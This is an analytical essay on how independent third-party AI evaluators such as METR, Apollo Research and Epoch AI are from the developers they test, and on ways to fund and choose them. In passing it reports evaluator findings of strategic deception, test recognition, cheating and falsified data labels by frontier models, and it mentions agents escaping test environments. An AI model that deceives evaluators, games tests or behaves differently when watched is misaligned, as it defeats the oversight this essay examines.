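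Other evidence suggests that the PCAOB has softened its approach. Its enforcement actions fell to 37 in 2025, the first decline since 2020, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360 reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. This doesn't prove that inspectors overlooked anything. The PCAOB doesn't depend on auditors for business, but it does depend on the government, which appoints its board and approves its budget, and outsiders can't easily tell when the government wants less scrutiny.

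### Product laboratories that people trust

Inspectors can do good work even when the companies they inspect pay them. For example, manufacturers pay UL, the American product-safety business whose testing company is UL Solutions, to test toasters, cables and batteries for dangers such as fire and electric shock. Products that pass may carry its mark. UL has worked on roughly these terms for more than a century, and electricians, shops and building inspectors still look for its mark.

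Many companies pay their inspectors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems across American industries and finds that the term "third party" covers very different kinds of inspectors. For example, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private laboratories test children's toys. Whether the inspector is public or private usually also determines whether the inspected company pays.

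Others can repeat most of UL's tests. If a laboratory passes a heater that overheats, a competitor, a customer or a government laboratory can buy the same heater and measure its temperature. The standard is public and often sets a numerical limit, which leaves less room for biased judgement. UL's inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that the product on sale is still the one that passed. TÜV Rheinland has said that its inspection of PIP didn't include a check of the finished product.

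Failures are also visible. Investigators can often trace a house fire to a particular appliance, and the mark on it identifies the laboratory that tested it. Hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, and within a few months UL had published a safety standard for their electrical systems and large retailers had started asking for it. The harm from vehicle exhaust, by contrast, can't be traced to the garage that passed the car.

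New York's garages also had repeatable tests and a large number of clients, so these can't be the whole explanation. The clearest difference is that the people who want UL's certificate lose money from a bad test. Fire insurers paid for UL's early work in the 1890s because they had to pay when a building burned down. Retailers demand a mark because they don't want lawsuits and recalls, and many electrical codes and workplace rules require approved equipment. Manufacturers pay the testing fee, but they would gain nothing from a more lenient laboratory if retailers and regulators refused its mark.

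A long record and a trusted name are weaker evidence of reliable inspection than a trial with surprise rechecks. Auditors in Gujarat kept their certification for years while inventing readings, and investors trusted AAA ratings that later proved wrong. UL also has an easier job than most of the inspectors described here, because a heater doesn't try to deceive the laboratory and its manufacturer rarely changes the design every few weeks.

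### Conditions for honest inspection

Across these cases, client payment has done least harm where most of the following conditions held:

- **Someone else can repeat the test, and does.** Gujarat's readings were always repeatable, but that made no difference until somebody went back to the plants without warning.
- **The people who rely on the certificate lose out if it is wrong, and can refuse it.** Insurers and retailers can refuse a weak safety mark. Neighbours of a polluting plant can't refuse its audit.
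- **Failures appear soon and point to the tester.** Courts were still arguing about PIP's certifier eleven years after the implants came off the market.
- **The client doesn't decide what the inspector examines.** A certificate for a factory's procedures can be accurate while the product is dangerous.
- **The fee covers the work.** An audit that costs less than its laboratory tests is probably a purchased signature.
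- **Someone acts on a bad report.** The plants that cleaned up in Gujarat were the ones that faced closure.

Mortgage ratings before 2008 failed on nearly all of these.

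## How dependent are AI evaluators on the companies they test?

Unlike the rating agencies, METR, one of the best-known AI evaluators, takes no money from the companies it tests. But developers can influence an evaluator without paying it, because they decide which unreleased models it sees and often review its report before anyone else does.

### Fees, donations and free computing

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, wealthy individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and others. It also earns a little by advising the EU's AI Office. It turns down payments from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees, but it accepts large quantities of free tokens from the companies. METR needs some of these tokens to test the developers' models. It also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them a subsidy.

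Donations can also bias an evaluator, but in the opposite direction from a client's payments. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and donors who share that concern may be keener to fund an evaluator that keeps finding reasons for it. The effect can't be overwhelming, because METR also publishes reassuring conclusions, such as its judgement that AI agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was looking for one.

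Apollo Research prefers to be paid for its evaluations and generally asks for a fair market rate, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules have the same gap as the Illinois law, since a client who pays a fixed fee can still decide not to come back. The published rules also set no limit on how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer. Apollo lists 18 assessments between August 2024 and October 2026, 13 of them of OpenAI models. Although these figures don't measure income, losing OpenAI as a client would clearly hurt Apollo.

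Apollo has also become a business. At the end of 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term donors, and its leaders were spending much of their time fundraising. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and raised money from venture investors. It now has a separate team building tools to monitor AI agents, which Apollo Research (2026) plans to sell first to companies that lead in developing or using such agents. These could include companies whose models it evaluates.

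Company auditors had the same problem when they also sold consulting. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Apollo's ban on outside grants and investments doesn't obviously cover software sales. As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission first. It will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six.

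The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, sets different limits from METR on the support it accepts. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, its donors include a company that insures AI systems and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no current executives. No donor provides most of the money. Five developers have offered it free use of their models. AVERI plans a few pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditor, so these ties matter less than they would at METR. They could still matter when AVERI helps write the standards that auditors will apply.

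According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free model use, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline. Those that do need other funding, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the work needed.

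### Access that a developer can withdraw

Even an evaluator that takes no fees needs the developer's cooperation to test its next model. In an appendix on independence, Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access, even if nobody asks them to. They add that bad publicity after a safety incident could lead evaluators to soften critical conclusions. The argument is plausible, but the appendix contains no data on how often either happens.

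The same paper does cite such data for aviation, where the American regulator let some Boeing employees certify aircraft parts on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. A similar anonymous survey of staff at AI evaluators would be cheap and more informative than published policies.

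The best evidence so far comes from METR's candid comments on its Frontier Risk Report. METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this dependence affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let any company leave silently before approving the use of its confidential information. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

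An evaluator that depends on the company may demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is usually good practice, but readers can't see what standard METR applied. Because companies could withdraw silently, readers also can't tell whether a fifth company did so. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

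Developers sometimes stop giving evaluators access. Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, and Apollo's list includes no Anthropic model after Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo declined to assess formally in February 2026. Neither case shows that Anthropic was punishing anyone. Apollo had complained of too little time, and either side might have decided that another hurried test wasn't worth doing. But other evaluators can see that access may end, and may become more cautious even if the reasons were innocent.

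Developers have recently given some outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Apollo Research argued that useful testing requires evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as employees. In November, it described a four-month pilot with OpenAI, in which six evaluators cover training, testing and internal use. Apollo promises public reports, including on the pilot's limits. The pilot should uncover much more than a three-day test of a finished model. But it also brings evaluators into daily contact with the people they are judging, one of the conditions that Bazerman and colleagues blamed for unconscious bias among accountants.

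### What the contract lets an evaluator publish

OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign nondisclosure agreements, and it approves their publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and the clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. The confidential information includes the contract's terms and the assessor's own results from any unreleased version of a model.

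Another excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work based on a version already available to the public. The restriction therefore applies mainly before launch and to versions that are never released. Suppose a tester gets a nerve-agent recipe from an early version, and OpenAI then retrains the model before release. The tester may describe how the released model behaves but would need permission to reveal what the earlier one did. Most confidentiality duties in that excerpt end after two years, when the finding would be mainly of historical interest.

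Evaluators can negotiate more control over what they publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained agreements that gave the four companies no right to approve the final text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes. They could still remove their own confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some of the removed information would have supported METR's main claims, so a company that can't veto a conclusion can still make it look less well founded.

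Evaluators also impose confidentiality rules on their own staff. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on an unreleased model may see its answers, and everyone at METR refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about any one company's abilities. METR considers it a mistake even to confirm that it does not have access to a model.

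These rules are reasonable for an organisation that holds several competitors' secrets, and without them developers would probably share less. But they mean that nobody can learn anything from METR's silence about a model.

Evaluators need some privacy from the developers they test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that discussions of outside testing have focused on protecting the developer and neglected the evaluator's privacy. Tests usually run on the developer's servers, so the developer could read the questions and train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to do this. OpenAI says it arranges for testers' data to be deleted where necessary, but evaluators have few ways to check.

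### Former colleagues and shares

Miles Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people outside the developers test frontier models full time. METR then had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had between 15 and 20. Many people with the right skills have worked for a developer or could earn more by joining one. Brundage ran OpenAI's policy research before he co-founded AVERI, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI.

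Former insiders know how a company works and where it is likely to cut corners. Brundage told Fortune that his years at OpenAI taught him that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). The prospect of a future job at a developer may be a more worrying influence than a past one. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff because it needs people who can follow the developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments. A researcher who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to offend it that no rule on fees would remove.

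Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce real or apparent conflicts with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable, and OpenAI released most former employees from such clauses in 2024 after a public outcry. Until then, a former employee who became an evaluator could have faced a legal threat for publishing a true but damaging finding.

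Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluation of that company. As published, the rule doesn't cover someone who owns shares in a competitor, although that person would gain from an unfavourable report. There are so few developers that a large holding in any of them could affect a person's judgement of all the others. METR promises that if it can't remove a conflict, it will disclose it in the assessment concerned.

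### The FrontierMath disclosure

In 2024, a contract hid an evaluator's dependence on a developer from people who worked for the evaluator. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released the FrontierMath test that November. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and the best models could solve only about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper saying that OpenAI had supported the work.

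Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. After a contractor complained publicly in January 2025, Epoch admitted that its contract had prevented it from disclosing it until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had made only an oral promise not to train models on them. Epoch apologised and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

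Epoch then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It said it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems to check whether a model did suspiciously well on those OpenAI had seen. It also promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding and access to data. When it later added a harder set of problems, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding. Epoch now presents itself to donors as a neutral source of "trustworthy data" (Epoch AI, *Support us*), so it has a strong reason to avoid another such episode.

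Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%, far below the one OpenAI had announced. The two tests differed in the version of the model, the set of problems and the amount of computation, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder. The main failure was secrecy, and under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published later that year, an agreement's terms are still confidential.

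### Unwelcome findings that reached the public

Evaluators have published several other findings that developers would have preferred not to see. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had largely fixed the problem. A year later, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. METR also reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

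Apollo's assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an even better example, because Apollo declined to reassure the public despite favorable results. It was a paid evaluator, and Astra was the most important product of its most frequent client. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days. Apollo concluded that the low rates were "not substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

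These cases make it hard to argue that access or payment silences evaluators altogether. They are much weaker evidence about how often evaluators soften a finding, because any findings that were removed or toned down before publication are not public. The published findings also did the developers fairly little harm. Anthropic could say it had fixed the early version of Opus 4, and METR's Frontier Risk Report found much the same weakness at all four companies. The hardest test of an evaluator's independence would be a serious finding about a finished model, shortly before a launch that the developer did not intend to delay.

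### A first standard for evaluators

In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. The founders were METR, AVERI, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and a research group at Princeton. They released their first standard, AEF-1, at a public launch in San Diego hosted by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory (Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*).

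AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations described as independent and third-party. It covers the evaluator's freedom from the developer, the access it needs and what it should disclose about the work. Each evaluator has had to negotiate these terms alone, in confidential contracts. If the main evaluators all insist on the same terms, a developer can't easily play them off against one another. A shared minimum should also keep a small evaluator from looking difficult when it asks for something METR already gets.

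It is only a minimum, though. Brundage, whose AVERI colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for full audits. Its writers come largely from organisations that do or study evaluations, which probably made it more practical but means evaluators set the criteria for judging their own independence.

Compliance with AEF-1 is voluntary. The founding members have the most obvious reason to follow it, but membership of the forum doesn't prove that any particular evaluation met the standard. Apollo, Irregular and Gray Swan were not among the founders. A developer that finds the conditions inconvenient could hire a firm that has not accepted them, and the forum issues no licence that it could revoke. Regulators could give such a standard more force, but in June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants*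 (2026), what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have under the EU's Code of Practice.

### How far the comparison with rating agencies holds

| | Rating agencies before 2008 | AI evaluators in December 2026 | Position of AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of income | Mainly issuers | Fees, donations and public money | Better for now |
| Number of clients | Many bond issuers, but only about a dozen main arrangers of subprime deals | A handful of frontier developers | Worse |
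| Who relies on the verdict | Investors, often with money at stake | Developers, officials and readers of system cards | Better for now |
| Legal force of the verdict | Rules tied investments and capital to ratings | Usually none | Better for now |
| Comparability of methods | Similar scales, often for the same bond | Different tests, and no common scale | Worse |
| How soon errors show | Within a few years for mortgage securities | Within days for some weak safeguards, perhaps never for rare dangers | Too early to tell |
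| Liability | Investors seldom won in court | Courts have no settled standard | Too early to tell |
| Access | The issuer supplied the data, but wanted a rating in order to sell | The developer can launch without the evaluator | Worse before release, better after it |

Having so few clients is a serious weakness for an evaluator, because it can't replace a frontier developer that stops cooperating. A rating agency that lost one of the main mortgage arrangers suffered too, but it still had thousands of ordinary companies to rate.

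The lack of common methods makes leniency harder to detect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that assessors' results are difficult to compare without technical standards. Economists could measure how S&P's ratings changed after 1974 because Moody's had graded the same bonds on a similar scale. Two AI evaluators seldom run the same test on the same version of a model with the same computing budget. If one of them became slightly more lenient after accepting fees, researchers would have few comparable results from which to detect it. The absence of a single grade like AAA does help slightly, because a developer has less to gain from pressing for a marginally better verdict.

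Before release, evaluators also have less bargaining power than the rating agencies had. A bank could hardly sell a CDO without a rating, so it had to satisfy at least one agency. In the United States, a developer can sell a model that no outsider has tested. After release, an AI evaluation is easier to check than a rating was. Few buyers of a CDO could have examined the thousands of loans behind it, but rivals, academics and customers can all try a released model, and some of them would like to show that an evaluator missed something. They can't check models that a company uses only internally, or abilities that only a version without safeguards would reveal.

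Two of AI evaluators' main advantages are their sources of income and the small legal role of their verdicts, and they could lose both. Almost nobody today is required to buy or hold only approved models, so an inflated assessment does less damage than an inflated AAA credit rating did. From 2028, the Illinois law will require annual audits, and the companies being audited will mostly pay the auditors' fees.

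## Which ways of choosing and paying testers would make them more independent?

Governments still have time to give AI auditors a better arrangement than the rating agencies had, because the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. They could let developers keep paying their auditors but regulate the arrangement, or they could change who chooses and pays the auditors. Nobody knows which would work best for frontier AI. In Appendix G of *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers, but they don't recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They call for more research.

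Any way of choosing and paying testers has to deal with developers shopping for a favorable opinion, testers' fear of losing clients, unconscious bias, and developers' control over what testers examine and publish.

### Client payment under stricter rules

The mildest reform still lets developers choose and pay their testers, and usually see the results first, but restricts what developers and testers may do. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for an auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also propose a nonprofit to supervise auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, also proposes public registers of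 assurance professionals and published disciplinary decisions.

Of these rules, rotation has the most direct effect on a tester's finances. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer it could keep indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, those future fees are worth about $20 million today, and the firm risks losing all of it if it fails the developer's model. If the law limits each engagement to three years, a firm finishing its first audit risks only about $3.5 million, and in the third year it has no future fees from that client to lose. But it will soon need a new client, and other developers will have seen how it treated the last one. As long as developers choose their auditors, a strict firm may find that none of them will hire it. Auditors in Gujarat made up readings even though the state already had a three-year limit.

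Another rule would cap the share of a tester's income that comes from one client. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes such a cap in its plan for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), and would adjust it to the size of the market. The adjustment matters because a firm that works only for the six developers that signed the White House Accord will get at least a sixth of its income (about 17%) from its largest client. A cap of 10% would therefore shut out specialists and leave the work to firms with plenty of other business, which may be harder to sway but tend to know less about frontier models.

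Banning firms from consulting for the companies they audit would stop them from judging systems they had helped to build, and would leave them with less income to lose if a client left. It would also force evaluators such as Apollo Research, which plans to sell monitoring tools to AI companies, to choose between testing a company's models and selling it other services.

Established audit firms like this approach. Desai, whose own firm would benefit, points to a new service that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai also thinks neither auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' trade body, wants to keep more discretion. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate", at times and depths that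 suit the model and the risk.

None of these rules does much about unconscious bias, because the tester still works for the developer. A supervisor could set the scope of an audit itself so that clients can't narrow it, but it might set it badly. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

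### A levy, with testers assigned by a public body

Under a levy, developers still pay for testing, but through a common fund. A public body assigns each developer a tester and pays the tester from the fund. The developer can't choose or dismiss its tester, and the public body can set the scope of the testing and read the findings before the developer does.

The levy could be very small. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A levy of 0.1% would have raised $17 million from this company alone that quarter, or $68 million over a year at the same revenue. That is almost seven times what Congress allots CAISI, and somewhat less than the £66 million a year that Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. It would pay for 68 audits at the second of the four assurance levels,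 at $1 million each.

But a levy on revenue would collect nothing from a developer that has yet to earn any. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, observes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, suggest a levy of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million. But a developer that rents its computers would owe less than one that buys them, because it has less capital spending. A levy on total development costs would avoid both problems.

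Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money and that an independent nonprofit run the fund and choose the assessors. No single company could dismiss its assessor, but the plan's weakness is that it is voluntary, so the companies together could stop contributing if the fund kept choosing strict ones. A levy set by law would be harder for them to stop paying.

The idea has support from at least one company that would have to pay. Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework* and suggests a common industry fund and random assignment of evaluators, particularly when the stakes are high. However, the document presents these only as options. It recommends requiring developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them, much as Illinois already requires of auditors. In finance, the SEC never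 used its power under section 939F to set up an assignment system.

Testers who are assigned their work have no reason to please the developer, but they may have little reason to do the job well. Anthropic suggests officials could rate testers on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign work only to the best. Officials can judge reasoning without waiting for a disaster, although testers would probably learn to write reports that score well.

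ARI proposes a compromise for a mature market. For each area of risk, such as biological weapons or hacking, the developer would pick one accredited verifier and the government would assign another. Both would receive their fees through a fund run by the regulator. A significant difference between the two assessments would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

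The effect could be large. Suppose a model must satisfy both testers from the earlier illustrative calculation, the lenient one chosen by the developer and the strict one assigned by the government. If their mistakes are independent, 12 of the 100 unsafe models pass, along with about 834 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a passed model is unsafe is then 1.4%, compared with 6.4% for the lenient tester alone and 2.3% for the strict one. However, 66 safe models fail, instead of 45 with the strict tester alone. Pairing testers would also produce a series of comparable verdicts on the same systems, which AI evaluation now lacks. A regulator could use these to spot a firm that keeps passing models that others fail.

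Testers paid through a levy would still need access to a company's models and records. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic auditing, proposed that an oversight board certify auditors who had no contract with the company, and that a regulator arrange their access to data. Auditors with a legal right to the evidence would have less need to stay on good terms with the developer.

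### Government testers

If government officials do the testing, taxpayers pay for it, the government sees the results first, and the testers don't risk losing a client to a rival agency that gives better verdicts. But developers can still refuse access where participation is voluntary, as it is in Britain and the United States, so government testers need legal powers to be fully free of pressure to please developers.

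ARI would start with government testing because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers today. Federal teams would test models, while a separate team examined each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent supervisors at the largest banks. Even if private verifiers later took over much of this work, the government would still do some of it in every area and decide whether a developer's framework was adequate. Anthropic also thinks government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace private ones.

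Governments struggle to hire the right people because developers can pay far more. The British institute's technical staff of more than 100 shows that money and political support can overcome this, at least for a while. ARI suggests housing American testers in a body with special powers over hiring and pay, such as a national laboratory. According to King, the draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current allotment.

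Critics also doubt that officials can keep up with the technology. ARI thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously as their number grows. Contractors could help with this. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes arrangements in which a government builds tests with private specialists or gives outside organisations grants to build them. Officials could then run tests that outsiders had designed or helped to design.

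Political pressure is harder to remove. An administration might want a favourable result for a company it regards as a national asset, or an unfavourable one for a company it dislikes. Staff at CAISI have already been asked to report informally to a White House office. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", although the official arrangements are voluntary. A government tester's bias could run for or against a developer and change after an election, so its direction is harder for readers to guess than that of bias in a report they know the developer paid for.

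Under the protections Anthropic proposes, an agency could act only on violations listed in law, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and might need to ask a court for any remedy. These protections limit what officials can do with a test result, but they don't stop a minister from pressing for a different one. Publishing the methods and findings, except where secrecy is necessary, would help more against such pressure.

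### Licensed verifiers that compete

In April 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to achieve those outcomes. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators.

Dean Ball, another policy writer, proposed a voluntary version called private governance. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a developer certified by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned this approach into model legislation for licensed verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom takes no donations from corporations, so it lacks the direct financial stake that audit firms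 have.

In all these versions, the developer chooses its verifier from a licensed pool and normally pays it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government and the developer would see the result at the same time, so the developer would find it harder to hide. Licensing also sets a minimum level of competence, but it doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient firm in the pool.

King supports the bill and expects competition to reward excellence, because no developer will want a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer facing a launch date may care much more about speed and price than rigour, and a verifier can be fast and cheap by checking less carefully. New York's garages competed for motorists in much the same way.

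Even Fathom concedes, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risk. This is probably because a company that volunteers for certification wants a certificate that customers, courts or insurers will respect, while one that needs it to comply with the law may only want the easiest pass.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field", as Fathom puts it. The threat of losing a licence works well when failures are common and visible, as with faulty heaters. Catastrophes caused by AI models are too rare to provide the same feedback, and by the time one exposed a lax verifier, the harm would already be done.

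Suppose that a developer has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year if its verifier is strict, and a 1% chance if its verifier is lax. For a verifier that oversees three developers for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is 94% if it is strict and 74% if it is lax. A regulator who began by thinking the two equally likely would still think, after a decade without a catastrophe, that there was a 44% chance the verifier was lax. The regulator would have learned little from the ten years, even though a lax verifier makes a catastrophe five times as likely.

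Regulators would need to rely on more frequent signs of poor work, such as minor incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities that a verifier overlooked. Repeating some of the tests would work best. The FRONTIER Act allows this, because a verifier could lose its licence even if no model it approved had harmed anyone.

Gabriel Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the case for private verifiers is circular. Supporters want private verifiers because they doubt the government's expertise, yet the government would need that expertise to judge the verifiers. The objection is strong but a little overstated, because checking a sample takes far fewer people than doing all the work. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the readings, together with the other reforms, was enough to keep auditors careful. But the government would still need a small team as skilled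 as the verifiers, and probably more skilled.

Weil also objects to protecting certified developers from lawsuits, because they would have a reason to do whatever earns the certificate but less reason to reduce other risks. ARI and Anthropic reject such protection for developers that comply with a federal regime. Under Connecticut's pilot, which allows up to five IVOs, a certificate will help a company in court but won't fully shield it.

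### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil would replace verifiers with insurers. A law would require frontier developers to carry insurance against the harm they cause to others. The developer would choose its insurer and pay a premium, and the insurer would assess the developer or hire specialists to do so. The insurer would see the findings first and could demand improvements as a condition of cover. An insurer that cleared a dangerous company would have to pay the claims, whereas a verifier would lose some reputation at most.

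A developer with a 0.5% chance each year of causing $5 billion of insured damage has expected claims of $25 million a year. If an assessor favors the developer by putting the chance at 0.1%, an insurer that charges only for expected claims will charge $5 million a year and lose an average of $20 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to hire assessors who find problems, and to let them look where they like.

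Fire insurers supported UL's early work for the same reason, and American car insurers still fund an institute that rates car safety. The Institute for Law and AI explains that insurers also gain when customers become safer after buying a policy, so they offer things like driver training and devices that monitor driving.

Insurers have very little data on losses caused by frontier AI. Weil answers that they have priced new risks before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors, by charging more where they were unsure. Developers would then have a reason to make their models easier to evaluate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a less encouraging precedent. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a way to check that customers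 had the protections they claimed. They could price the risk but did little to make customers reduce it. AI insurers have the same trouble seeing what their customers do.

Insurance policies designed specifically for AI are also still rare. Hughes, an industry figure quoted in Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, expects compulsory audits to help insurers design clearer cover. This reverses Weil's order, in which compulsory insurance leads to the audits. A government might need to build up both together.

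Competition may also lead insurers to charge too little. Weil notes that an insurer that charges too much will lose the client. If five insurers estimate the same developer's risk, the most optimistic one can offer the lowest premium and will tend to win the business, so shopping for insurers resembles shopping for testers. The insurer pays for its mistake only if a claim arrives in time. In the example, there is a 95% chance of no claim in ten years, during which the insurer would collect $50 million and appear to have been right.

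No insurer could cover the largest losses. COVID-19 did an estimated $16 trillion of damage in the United States, and Weil accepts that no private fund could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. In the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss was $100 million. But an insurer with $20 billion of capital can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. It therefore has almost as little reason as a paid auditor to investigate the dangers that worry governments most.

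Several proposals try to extend the cover:

- Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do. Each would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety.
- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers according to their risk, without private insurers in between. But Trout concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential disaster.
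- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The money is already there when someone needs it, though it covers no more than investors were willing to risk.

Weil also argues that the same precautions prevent moderate and extreme harm, so insurers who insist on good security will reduce both kinds. This is plausible for model theft and for agents that escape their test environments. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a developer might go years without a small claim and still have a model that could help cause an epidemic. For such risks, Weil would add public oversight, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones.

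### Payment by customers or investors

The people who rely on a test could pay for it, as investors paid for credit ratings until the 1970s. They would choose the tester and see its report first, and the developer could not withhold the tester's fee.

Everyone who would benefit from a test would prefer somebody else to pay for it. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million, and 10,000 businesses would each gain $500 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $5 million, so the test is worth doing. But no business will spend $1 million to gain $500, and if a few of them organise a collection, the rest can wait and read the result for free. The organisers could show the report only to subscribers, but then the public would learn nothing from it, and copies would probably leak anyway.

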